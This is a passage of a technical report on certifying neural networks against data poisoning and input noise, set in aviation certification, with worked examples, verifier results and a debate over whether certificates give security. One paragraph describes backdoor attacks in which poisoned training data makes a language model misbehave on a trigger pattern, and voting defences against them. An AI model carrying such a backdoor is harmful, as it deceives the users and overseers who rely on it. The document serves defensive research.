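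At w = 0, the gradients are −1, −4 and −9, which add up to −14. A label error of 1 can change them by 1, 2 and 3 respectively, so the worst single error is in the last label, and the sum lies between −17 and −11. Dividing by three and multiplying by the step size puts w between 0.39 and 0.61 after one step, and these limits are exact.

In the second step, w can be anywhere in that interval. The sum of the gradients lies between −8.5 and −5.5 with correct labels, and between −11.5 and −2.5 with one wrong label. The update adds the smallest upward movement to the lowest w, which gives a lower limit of 0.48, and the largest upward movement to the highest w, which gives an upper limit of 1.02. Neither combination can occur, because a low w is further from 1, so its gradient is larger and moves it up further. The true range is 0.59 to 0.91.

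| Steps | w with correct labels | Limits from interval calculation | True range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.39 to 0.61 | 0.39 to 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.48 to 1.02 | 0.59 to 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.97 | −0.44 to 2.38 | 0.76 to 1.18 |
| 10 | 1.00 | −11.1 to 13.1 | 0.79 to 1.21 |

If the sign of w decided between two classes, the limits after two steps would prove that no permitted label error could change a prediction. After five steps they would no longer prove this, although the true range stays well above zero. This happens because the interval calculation adds up the effects of earlier differences, while gradient descent shrinks those effects in this example.

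This explains why Sosnin and colleagues often needed large batches and few passes through the data to get meaningful guarantees. In a large batch, n altered examples have less influence on the average gradient. In their poisoning experiments on real data, training lasted one to three passes. The calculation usually less than doubles the training time.

In one experiment, researchers retrained only the final layer of a small network that separates normal from abnormal retinal scans, to add a disease it had not seen. Each batch had 6,000 scans, half of them showing the new disease. The guaranteed accuracy fell to that of the original network only when about 600 scans per batch could have wrong labels, which is 20% of the scans with the new disease. In another experiment, they retrained the last layers of a network that predicts steering angles from road images, allowing up to 300 slightly wrong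 labels. This guarantee depended strongly on how wrong each label could be.

If an altered example can be anything, its gradient has no limit, and neither do the weights. The developer then has to clip the gradients during training. If clipping keeps every gradient between −κ and κ, n arbitrary new examples contribute at most nκ to the sum of gradients in either direction.

A certificate for removed examples would be useful after a detector is approved. Suppose the developer then discovers 50 badly labelled photographs. If the certificate covers the removal of up to 50 examples, the developer knows which of the detector's answers would stay the same after retraining without those photographs. However, the certificate assumes the same starting weights, settings and data order, so the developer still has to retrain the detector to find out what a new seed would change.

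### Solving each step exactly

The intervals in the example grew because the calculation left out the link between a weight and its gradient. Mixed-integer programming preserves such links. It finds the lowest or highest value of a quantity under a list of conditions, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Those variables can record, for example, whether a neuron is active or a label is wrong.

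*MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) illustrates the benefit with a network with two inputs, each between 0 and 2. Its output is max(0, x₁ − x₂) − max(0, x₁ + x₂). Interval arithmetic limits the first term to between 0 and 2 and the second to between 0 and 4, so it limits the output to between −4 and 2. But x₁ − x₂ can't exceed x₁ + x₂, because x₂ is never negative, so the output can't be above 0. The solver finds this limit because it uses the same x₁ and x₂ in both terms.

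They describe one whole training step in this way and solve for the lowest and highest value of each weight. Only those limits carry over to the next step. For the line f(x) = wx, this would give the true range at every step. The table compares their certified accuracy (the share of test points with a provably correct answer) with that of FullCert, an earlier interval method by the same researchers. Every feature of every training example may change by up to the amount shown.

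| Data | Largest change | FullCert | MIBP-Cert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in two interlocking half-circles | 0.0001 | 83.9% | 83.3% |
| Points in two interlocking half-circles | 0.01 | 71.5% | 81.4% |
| Two species of iris | 0.1 | 88% | 100% |
| Two species of iris | 0.3 | 20% | 40% |
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 0.001 | 83% | 94% |
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 0.01 | 38% | 51% |

For very small changes, the intervals stay narrow enough to be useful, so the exact method has an advantage only with larger changes. An earlier version of Abstract Gradient Training reached 69.0% on the half-circles with changes of up to 0.01, which is also well below MIBP-Cert's result.

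The networks in these experiments are tiny. The one for the half-circles had 102 weights and was trained on 100 points. Each step required solving 204 optimisation problems, two for each weight. One pass through the data took 19 seconds even with the smallest changes, while the interval methods took a few hundredths of a second. A detector with 20 million weights would need 40 million optimisation problems per step, and each would be far larger.

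Lorenz and colleagues also applied the method to a systematic error, which a retraining test with random label errors would miss. They used a survey of 714 adults over 50 to predict how often each person visits a doctor. If people may have reported their mental health as one grade better than it was, 91.5% of the predictions provably stay the same. The method found no proof for the other 8.5%, which may or may not change. Most predictions were therefore stable, but the network was right for only 56.3% of people even with accurate data.

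Solving all the training steps together gives even tighter limits. Sosnin and colleagues tried this on a model with ten weights, trained for 14 steps on 128 points, one of which might have the wrong label. The interval calculation took 2 seconds and gave the weights a total range of 340, while the exact calculation took 54 minutes and gave a total range of 15. They confirmed the exact limits by retraining the model with each of the 128 possible errors. Retraining alone would have been enough in this case, but with five wrong labels there would be 264 million combinations to try.

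*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) adds the model's answer on a test input to the same optimisation problem. The solution is the worst possible attack, so it also gives a limit on the effect of any other attack. These experiments also used only small models.

### Certifying a vote

A developer can also choose a learning algorithm whose stability is easy to prove. For example, the developer can divide the training set into separate parts, train one model on each part with a fixed seed, and let the models vote. A wrong label affects only the model trained on the part that contains it. If 2,000 of 3,000 models vote "seven" and 1,000 vote "one", 499 wrong labels can't change the result, because at least 1,501 votes for "seven" remain.

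This proof works for any kind of network because it requires no calculation about the training. Sosnin and colleagues compared their interval bounds with published results for an ensemble of 3,000 models on handwritten digits. The ensemble had stronger guarantees against wrong labels in every case they tested, but it took about 20 hours, while the interval bounds took a few seconds.

For the aircraft detector, the method could protect against a few altered photographs. Protecting against 300 requires a lead of more than 600 votes, so the developer would have to train at least 601 detectors, each on about 166 photographs, and the aircraft would have to run them all. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) uses information from inside the networks to calculate how well such an ensemble withstands wrong labels. This can help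 because one wrong label often doesn't change the vote of the network trained on it.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) applies voting to language models. Its certificates cover an AI agent's calls to other software when up to 0.5% of the training data may be altered. The paper also tests voting against backdoor attacks, in which someone alters training examples so that the model misbehaves whenever a chosen pattern appears in its input. In these tests, voting reduced the attacks' success rate from 40–48% to below 6%. A certificate against backdoors must cover simultaneous changes to the training data and the input, so it combines algorithm robustness with model robustness. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) proposes another way to obtain such certificates.

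### Certificates from sampled retrainings

In *Robustness Certificates for Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*, Taheri, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2025) train a network thousands of times on altered data instead of calculating with intervals. They call the final weights unsafe if test accuracy has fallen by more than a chosen amount. They then train a second network to act as a barrier, a function of the weights that is positive for unsafe weights and at most zero for starting weights. A training step must never take the weights from a point where the barrier is at most zero to one where it is positive. If that condition always held, training could never end with unsafe weights.

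The second network learns from a finite number of runs, so they check the barrier on fresh ones, using the formula for N from the retraining test. They trained a residual network, a common design for image recognition, on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They used 2,000 runs to build the barrier and 600 to check it. Up to 20% of the training images could change by a straight-line distance of at most 0.52 over all pixels. With 99.99% confidence, test accuracy stays at 70% or more in all but 1.5% of such retrainings. On handwritten digits, where every training image could change, 1,800 fresh runs reduced the exceptions to 0.5%.

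These networks are much larger than those in the exact proofs, but the certificate is closer to a retraining test than to a proof. The 1.5% applies only to retrainings sampled as in the experiment, and an attacker would not choose at random. A developer could make the same statement without a barrier if none of the same 600 fresh runs lost more accuracy than the limit. The certificate also limits only the loss of accuracy, so it doesn't establish that the retrained models give similar answers.

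In *Probabilistic Robustness Certificates against Adversarial Attacks*, Taheri and Zamani (2026) extend the approach to training with random choices. To guarantee safe weights with 95% probability, the barrier must start at 0.05 or less, be at least 1 for unsafe weights, and not rise on average during training. A quantity that is never negative and averages at most 0.05 can reach 1 at most 5% of the time. Unlike the interval method, this approach allows for variation between seeds.

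### How far formal methods have come

MLEAP's conclusion about formal methods still holds for a deep network trained from scratch in the ordinary way, because none of the exact or interval methods gives useful limits for millions of weights and many passes through the data. Voting gives a proof for large networks, but only if the developer replaces the single detector with an ensemble. The conclusion is out of date for decision trees, very small networks, and final layers trained briefly in large batches on top of a fixed network. An applicant using one of these could give an assessor a proof that covers the worst label errors as well as typical ones.

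Such a proof still has to be combined with statistics, because most of the certificates apply to one input at a time and nobody can certify every image in the ODD. The applicant can certify a random sample instead. If the proof succeeds for 2,900 of 3,000 representative images, then with 95% confidence, the permitted changes to the training data cannot alter the model's answer for at least 96% of the images in the ODD. If the final layer trains in minutes, the applicant could also retrain it 59 times with new seeds, because the interval certificate does not cover changes of seed.

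## How to show that a trained model keeps its outputs

After training, every weight in the aircraft detector is known, so an engineer can calculate the detector's response to a noisy image without retraining it.

There are too many possible inputs to test them all. If each pixel in a 50-by-50 patch may stay the same or move up or down by one brightness level, there are 3^2500 possible patches, or about 10^1193. The evidence therefore has to come from a sample or from a proof that covers every case.

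### Expected noise and adverse conditions

For small disturbances such as sensor noise (LM-12), the engineer compares the detector's outputs for a clean image and a noisy copy, which requires no label. For adverse conditions such as fog, rare combinations and inputs outside the ODD (LM-13), the engineer also needs to know the right response. LM-13 also includes adversarial inputs, but an automated search that finds none doesn't prove that none exist.

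The ISO/IEC draft on statistical methods offers two tests for different situations. In a targeted test, the engineer applies a known disturbance to many inputs and counts how often the output changes more than it should. In a performance-drop test, the engineer measures how much performance drops between normal and unusual conditions. The engineer must set a limit for each test beforehand. The draft also requires tests of meaningful combinations of disturbances, since a detector may tolerate blur and low light separately but not together.

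A poor model can have a smaller performance drop than a good one. Suppose one detector finds 95% of aircraft in clear air and 75% in fog, while another finds 30% and 25%. The better detector drops by 20 points and the worse one by only 5. An applicant should therefore set a minimum for performance in fog as well as a limit on the drop.

### An interval bound on two neurons

A very small network is enough to show how a proof works:

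f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, x₁ − x₂)

The ReLU function, max(0, z), keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The network has one neuron for the sum of its inputs and one for the difference. A positive score means "aircraft". For x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5, the neurons give 1.5 and 0.5, so the score is 1.

Suppose noise can shift each input by up to 0.1. The engineer works through the network with ranges instead of single numbers:

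1. x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6.
2. The sum lies between 1.3 and 1.7, and the difference between 0.3 and 0.7. Both are always positive, so the ReLUs change nothing.
3. The score is at least 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6 and at most 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4.

The score stays positive, so no noise of this size can change the answer. The calculation also proves EASA's stability inequality with a tolerance of just over 0.4.

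These limits are wider than the score's true range. To reach 0.6, x₁ would have to be 0.9 in the sum and 1.1 in the difference at the same time, which is impossible. When both neurons are active, x₁ cancels out and the score is 2x₂, which lies between 0.8 and 1.2.

| Largest shift of each input | Limits from intervals | True range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 to 1.4 | 0.8 to 1.2 | Proof |
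| 0.3 | −0.2 to 2.1 | 0.4 to 1.6 | No conclusion, although the answer never changes |
| 0.6 | −1.4 to 2.7 | −0.2 to 2.2 | No conclusion from the intervals, but the input (1, −0.1) is a counterexample |

ISO/IEC lists the same three possible results for any formal method: a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion.

The interval method for training in the previous section has the same weakness, but its ranges widen with every gradient step. When the network is fixed, the ranges widen only from layer to layer. A network may have a few dozen layers, while training takes thousands of steps, so proofs about a fixed network can handle much larger networks than proofs about training.

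### Splitting cases and choosing better shapes

In the table's inconclusive case, shifts of up to 0.3 put x₁ between 0.7 and 1.3. The engineer can settle this case by splitting that range at 1 and repeating the interval calculation for each half. The score is at least 0.1 in both halves, which completes the proof. Programs that keep splitting until they prove every part or find a counterexample use a method called branch and bound.

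A solver can split on the neurons instead. If the difference neuron is active, the score is 2x₂, which is at least 0.4. If it is inactive, the score is x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.9. Either way the answer is "aircraft". With n undecided neurons there are up to 2^n such cases, or about 10^90 for 300 neurons. Solvers avoid checking most of them by discarding whole groups once a bound settles the answer. An exact solver always reaches a proof or a counterexample eventually, but it may take too long to be practical.

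Abstract interpretation encloses all the possible outputs in a simple shape. It is faster, and a correct implementation never accepts an unsafe network, but it may reach no conclusion. Intervals are the simplest shape. A zonotope also records where each variation comes from. With shifts of 0.1, it represents the inputs as

x₁ = 1 + 0.1a and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.1b

where a and b lie between −1 and 1. The sum is then 1.5 + 0.1a + 0.1b and the difference is 0.5 + 0.1a − 0.1b. Subtracting them cancels a and leaves 1 + 0.2b, which gives the exact range of 0.8 to 1.2. With shifts of 0.3, the difference neuron may be active or inactive, so no single expression of this kind is exact, and the method has to add a margin of error.

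The MLEAP Consortium measured how much the shape matters on a small network that detects craters in images from a space lander. When every pixel could vary by one brightness level, the consortium proved the answer stable for 1,129 of 1,312 images with zonotopes and for 1,212 with polytopes, which are more precise but take more computation. With two levels of variation, the figures fell to 72 and 157. The network may be unstable on some of the remaining images, but the difference between the two shapes shows that part of the fall comes from the method.

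A narrower description of the disturbance helped much more. Gamma radiation leaves bright lines on the camera's images. When the consortium let only the pixels on such a line change, to any value from black to white, it proved stability for 50% of the images. The share was 68% for one of the two classes and 25% for the other, a difference that ordinary noise tests might have missed.

### Proofs around one image and proofs for every input

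Most of these proofs are local, meaning they cover the neighbourhood of one test input. In ISO/IEC's example, an engineer proves that a network still recognises a car when the image rotates by up to 5 degrees. The proof does not cover a photograph of another car. A global proof covers every valid input, so someone has to describe the valid inputs mathematically. This is feasible for a collision-avoidance system whose inputs are a few physical quantities, but nobody has a formula that separates all realistic images of the sky from random pixels.

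Classifiers also have a problem at decision thresholds, where neighbouring inputs on either side get different answers. *Position* (2025), by Cullen, Montague and colleagues, describes a way around this that lets the model abstain. Two neighbouring inputs must then get the same answer unless the model abstains on at least one of them.

The two-neuron network can meet this condition everywhere. Shifting each input by up to 0.1 changes the sum and the difference by at most 0.2 each, so the score changes by at most 0.4 from any starting point. If the model abstains whenever the score is between −0.2 and 0.2, such a shift can never reverse its answer. In a deep network, the simplest way to find such a limit is to multiply the limits for the individual layers, but the product can be so large that the model would abstain on almost everything. Cullen and colleagues note that these methods support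 fewer network designs than randomised smoothing and often give weaker guarantees.

Randomised smoothing works with almost any network. The engineer adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the model on each and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the winning answer has a share of at least p and the runner-up a share of at most q, the vote cannot change within a distance of

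r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With brightness measured from 0 to 1, σ = 0.25, p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, r is about 0.32. This is a straight-line distance over all pixels. In an image of 64 by 64 pixels, it allows one pixel to change by 0.32 or all 4,096 to change by 0.005, which is little more than one of 255 brightness levels.

The shares p and q are estimated by sampling, so the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence. It also applies to the vote, not the original network, so an aircraft that relied on it would have to run the detector many times on every image.

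### MLEAP's experiments on three aviation systems

The MLEAP Consortium tried the methods on collision avoidance for drones, inspection of aircraft for damage, and transcription of air traffic control speech.

| System | Evidence on small disturbances | Evidence on adverse conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | Exact proofs over whole ranges of inputs: seven of ten properties proved, counterexamples to three | No separate tests |
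| Damage inspection | Proofs around 105 detections in 48 images | Blur, noise and brightness on 522 images |
| Speech transcription | Formal analysis of single recordings | Faster speech on 3,595 recordings; three accents |

ACAS Xu uses networks with five inputs, which describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, and five outputs, one for each possible advisory. The consortium used nnenum, an exact verifier for ReLU networks, to check ten properties. Each property is a condition on the outputs over a range of inputs. nnenum found 35 counterexamples to one property and a counterexample to each of two others. When it finds a counterexample, it doesn't identify which parts of the input range are safe, which a designer would need to know to decide where a backup system should take over.

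The consortium is too generous when it says that these networks satisfy LM-12 almost automatically because their response is linear. ReLU networks are linear only in pieces, and a piece can be very steep. The function 1000·max(0, x) has just two pieces, yet its output rises by 1 when x goes from 0 to 0.001. The consortium also argues that a proof over the whole ODD covers edge and corner cases, but this is true only for the properties it managed to prove.

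These networks came without their training procedure, so the consortium couldn't examine LM-11 at all, although it could still carry out these proofs.

For damage inspection, the consortium fine-tuned YOLOv5, an object detector with more than 21 million parameters, to find dents in photographs of aircraft. To make the proofs faster, it replaced the network's smooth activation function, SiLU, with a simpler one, LeakyReLU, and retrained the network. On a small test set, this change raised the average precision (a combined measure of missed and false detections) from 52% to 80% for dents visible in ordinary light, but lowered it from 67% to 15% for dents visible only under a lamp.

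The consortium then let the pixels on and around each detection vary by one brightness level. All 105 detections stayed the same, including the 44 that were wrong. Each analysis took about 30 minutes. Confidence scores could vary much more when the network had little confidence in the detection. One score of about 0.93 could change by only 0.0001, while another could range from 0.448 to 0.462. With larger disturbances, the enclosing shapes became too wide for the consortium to prove anything.

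In the tests for LM-13, detection of both kinds of dent was not robust to motion blur or increased brightness. Detection of dents visible under a lamp was somewhat more robust to ordinary blur, but its average precision still fell to around 30%. The consortium suggests adding more varied training images, which would mean training a new model.

The consortium analysed Wav2Vec, a network that converts speech into text, and describes this as the first use of formal methods on such a system. The consortium increased the noise on one recording in steps, but the hardware reached its limit before any word changed. The result is a lower bound on how much noise the transcription of those words can withstand in that recording.

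The speed tests were much broader. Wav2Vec and an older system, KALDI, both performed fairly well until the recordings were about 25% shorter, after which KALDI got worse faster. On recordings with German, Swiss German and Swiss French accents, KALDI's average word error rate (errors divided by words spoken) was between 0.88 and 0.91 at the original speed. Speeding up the German-accented recordings raised their rate to 0.97. KALDI would pass a test that limits the performance drop to 10 percentage points, even though it made about nine errors for every ten words spoken at the original speed.

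The consortium recommends formal methods for LM-12 and statistical or empirical tests for LM-13. Its results support this division for small networks, but for YOLOv5, a proof that covers one brightness level is far from sufficient for use with a real camera.

### What verification tools could do in 2025 and 2026

Developers of verification tools compare them in a yearly competition. Seven tools completed the 2025 competition, which had 25 sets of problems and networks ranging from about 100 parameters to 138 million (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines branch and bound with a method that encloses each neuron's output between two linear functions, and it runs on graphics processors. In the main part of the competition it settled 2,575 problems, 1,493 with proofs and 1,082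 with counterexamples.

Verification has become faster. For ACAS Xu, verifying one property originally took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. The competition allowed 116 seconds per property.

The size of the disturbance affects what a tool can prove as much as the number of parameters does. Some problems for the network of 138 million parameters changed only one pixel. In a set of problems about a moving camera, the camera moved as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. The object detector in the competition was simplified and took images of 52 by 52 pixels. The organisers of several sets also removed the easiest problems, so a tool's success rate on those sets would understate its performance on ordinary images.

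Collins Aerospace contributed a problem set built on networks of up to 262,000 parameters that estimate the remaining life of a mechanical component. Some of the properties to be proved require the estimate to stay stable when 2 to 16 sensor readings vary by 5% to 40%. Others require it to move in the right direction when a reading changes. A network that ignored its inputs would pass a stability test but not a test that its estimate falls as wear increases.

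Verifiers are software and have faults too. One set in the competition consisted entirely of networks with hidden counterexamples, so any claimed proof probably indicated a bug. Under the strict rules, the organisers counted 62 wrong or unsupported results in the main part of the competition. Of these, 55 came from a tool that relies on sampling and offers no guarantee when it reports a network as safe. Kaulen and colleagues' long-term goal is for tools to output proofs that others can check. An assessor could then check the proof with a simple program, without trusting the verifier.

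*VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) set the next round for July 2026 in Lisbon. A related competition deals with networks in a closed loop, and in 2026 it applied four tools to 12 problems (*ARCH26*, EasyChair, 2026). The closed loop matters for ACAS Xu because its advisories affect its later inputs.

### Whether a robustness certificate provides security

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not by itself make a model secure. A certificate gives the distance from an input to the nearest one with a different answer, but it doesn't show whether the current answer is right. If an attacker has already altered an image so that the detector misses an aircraft, the altered image can also have a certificate, and the nearest image with a different answer may then be one the detector gets right.

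They add that certificates can help attackers by showing them where not to search. Attackers can also choose a kind of change that the certificate doesn't cover, such as a rotation when the proof is about brightness. They fear that users who hear "guarantee" will neglect other protection.

The point about wrong answers applies mainly in service, where nobody knows the true label. Before approval, the applicant has labelled images. Suppose the detector is right on 90 of 100 clean test images, and the verifier proves each of those 90 answers stable against a given disturbance. An attacker limited to that disturbance cannot cause an error on any of the 90. Cullen and colleagues accept that a certificate guarantees a constant answer against an attacker who stays within its limits. In service, though, the crew cannot tell whether the current image resembles one of the 90 or one of the other 10,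 and calculating a new certificate on board would not help them find out.

Cullen and colleagues also answer two objections. The first is that partial protection is better than none. They agree, but think the false sense of security is likely to outweigh the benefit. The second is that certificates are still meant for specialists, who understand the limits. They respond that other people will rely on the results as the methods spread.

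Both replies are stronger for a certification authority than for the general public, because an assessor sees which disturbances the proof covers and can demand other evidence for the rest. The objection is weak against LM-12, since no one chooses the direction of sensor noise, but much stronger against using the same proofs as evidence of protection from attackers. Cullen and colleagues advise limiting access to certificates to people trusted with the model, which is easy to do in a confidential approval process.

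### After conversion and after retraining

Converting the detector for the aircraft's computer can change its outputs slightly, so EASA has the applicant repeat the stability and robustness checks as IMP-09 and IMP-10. The ISO/IEC draft recommends checking that the limits verified earlier still hold after a change of arithmetic. In the competition, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another, purely because of rounding.

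Sometimes the engineer can transfer a proof to the converted model. If conversion changes no score by more than 0.05, a proof that the original model's score stays above 0.1 guarantees that the converted model's score stays above 0.05. A proof that the original score stays above 0.02 is not enough, because the converted score could fall below zero. Both networks are fixed and known, so a verifier can in principle calculate the largest difference between their scores.

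Retraining offers no such shortcut, because the new weights don't exist until training ends. Suppose retraining turned the two-neuron network into

f′(x₁, x₂) = 3·max(0, x₁ + x₂) − 7·max(0, x₁ − x₂)

For x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5, the score is 4.5 − 3.5 = 1, as before. But if noise shifts the inputs to 1.1 and 0.4, the score is 4.5 − 4.9 = −0.4, and the network no longer detects the aircraft. The original network kept its answer for every shift below 0.5, while the new one changes its answer at a shift of 0.1. Similarly, the digit networks that differed only in their seeds had nearly equal accuracy but widely different shares of certified images.

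The applicant can reuse the test plan, the limits and the descriptions of the disturbances, but has to run every proof and test again on the new weights. In the damage-inspection experiments, the MLEAP Consortium switched to LeakyReLU for its formal analysis but ran the blur and brightness tests on the original SiLU network. An applicant who submitted both sets of results would not have complete evidence for either model.
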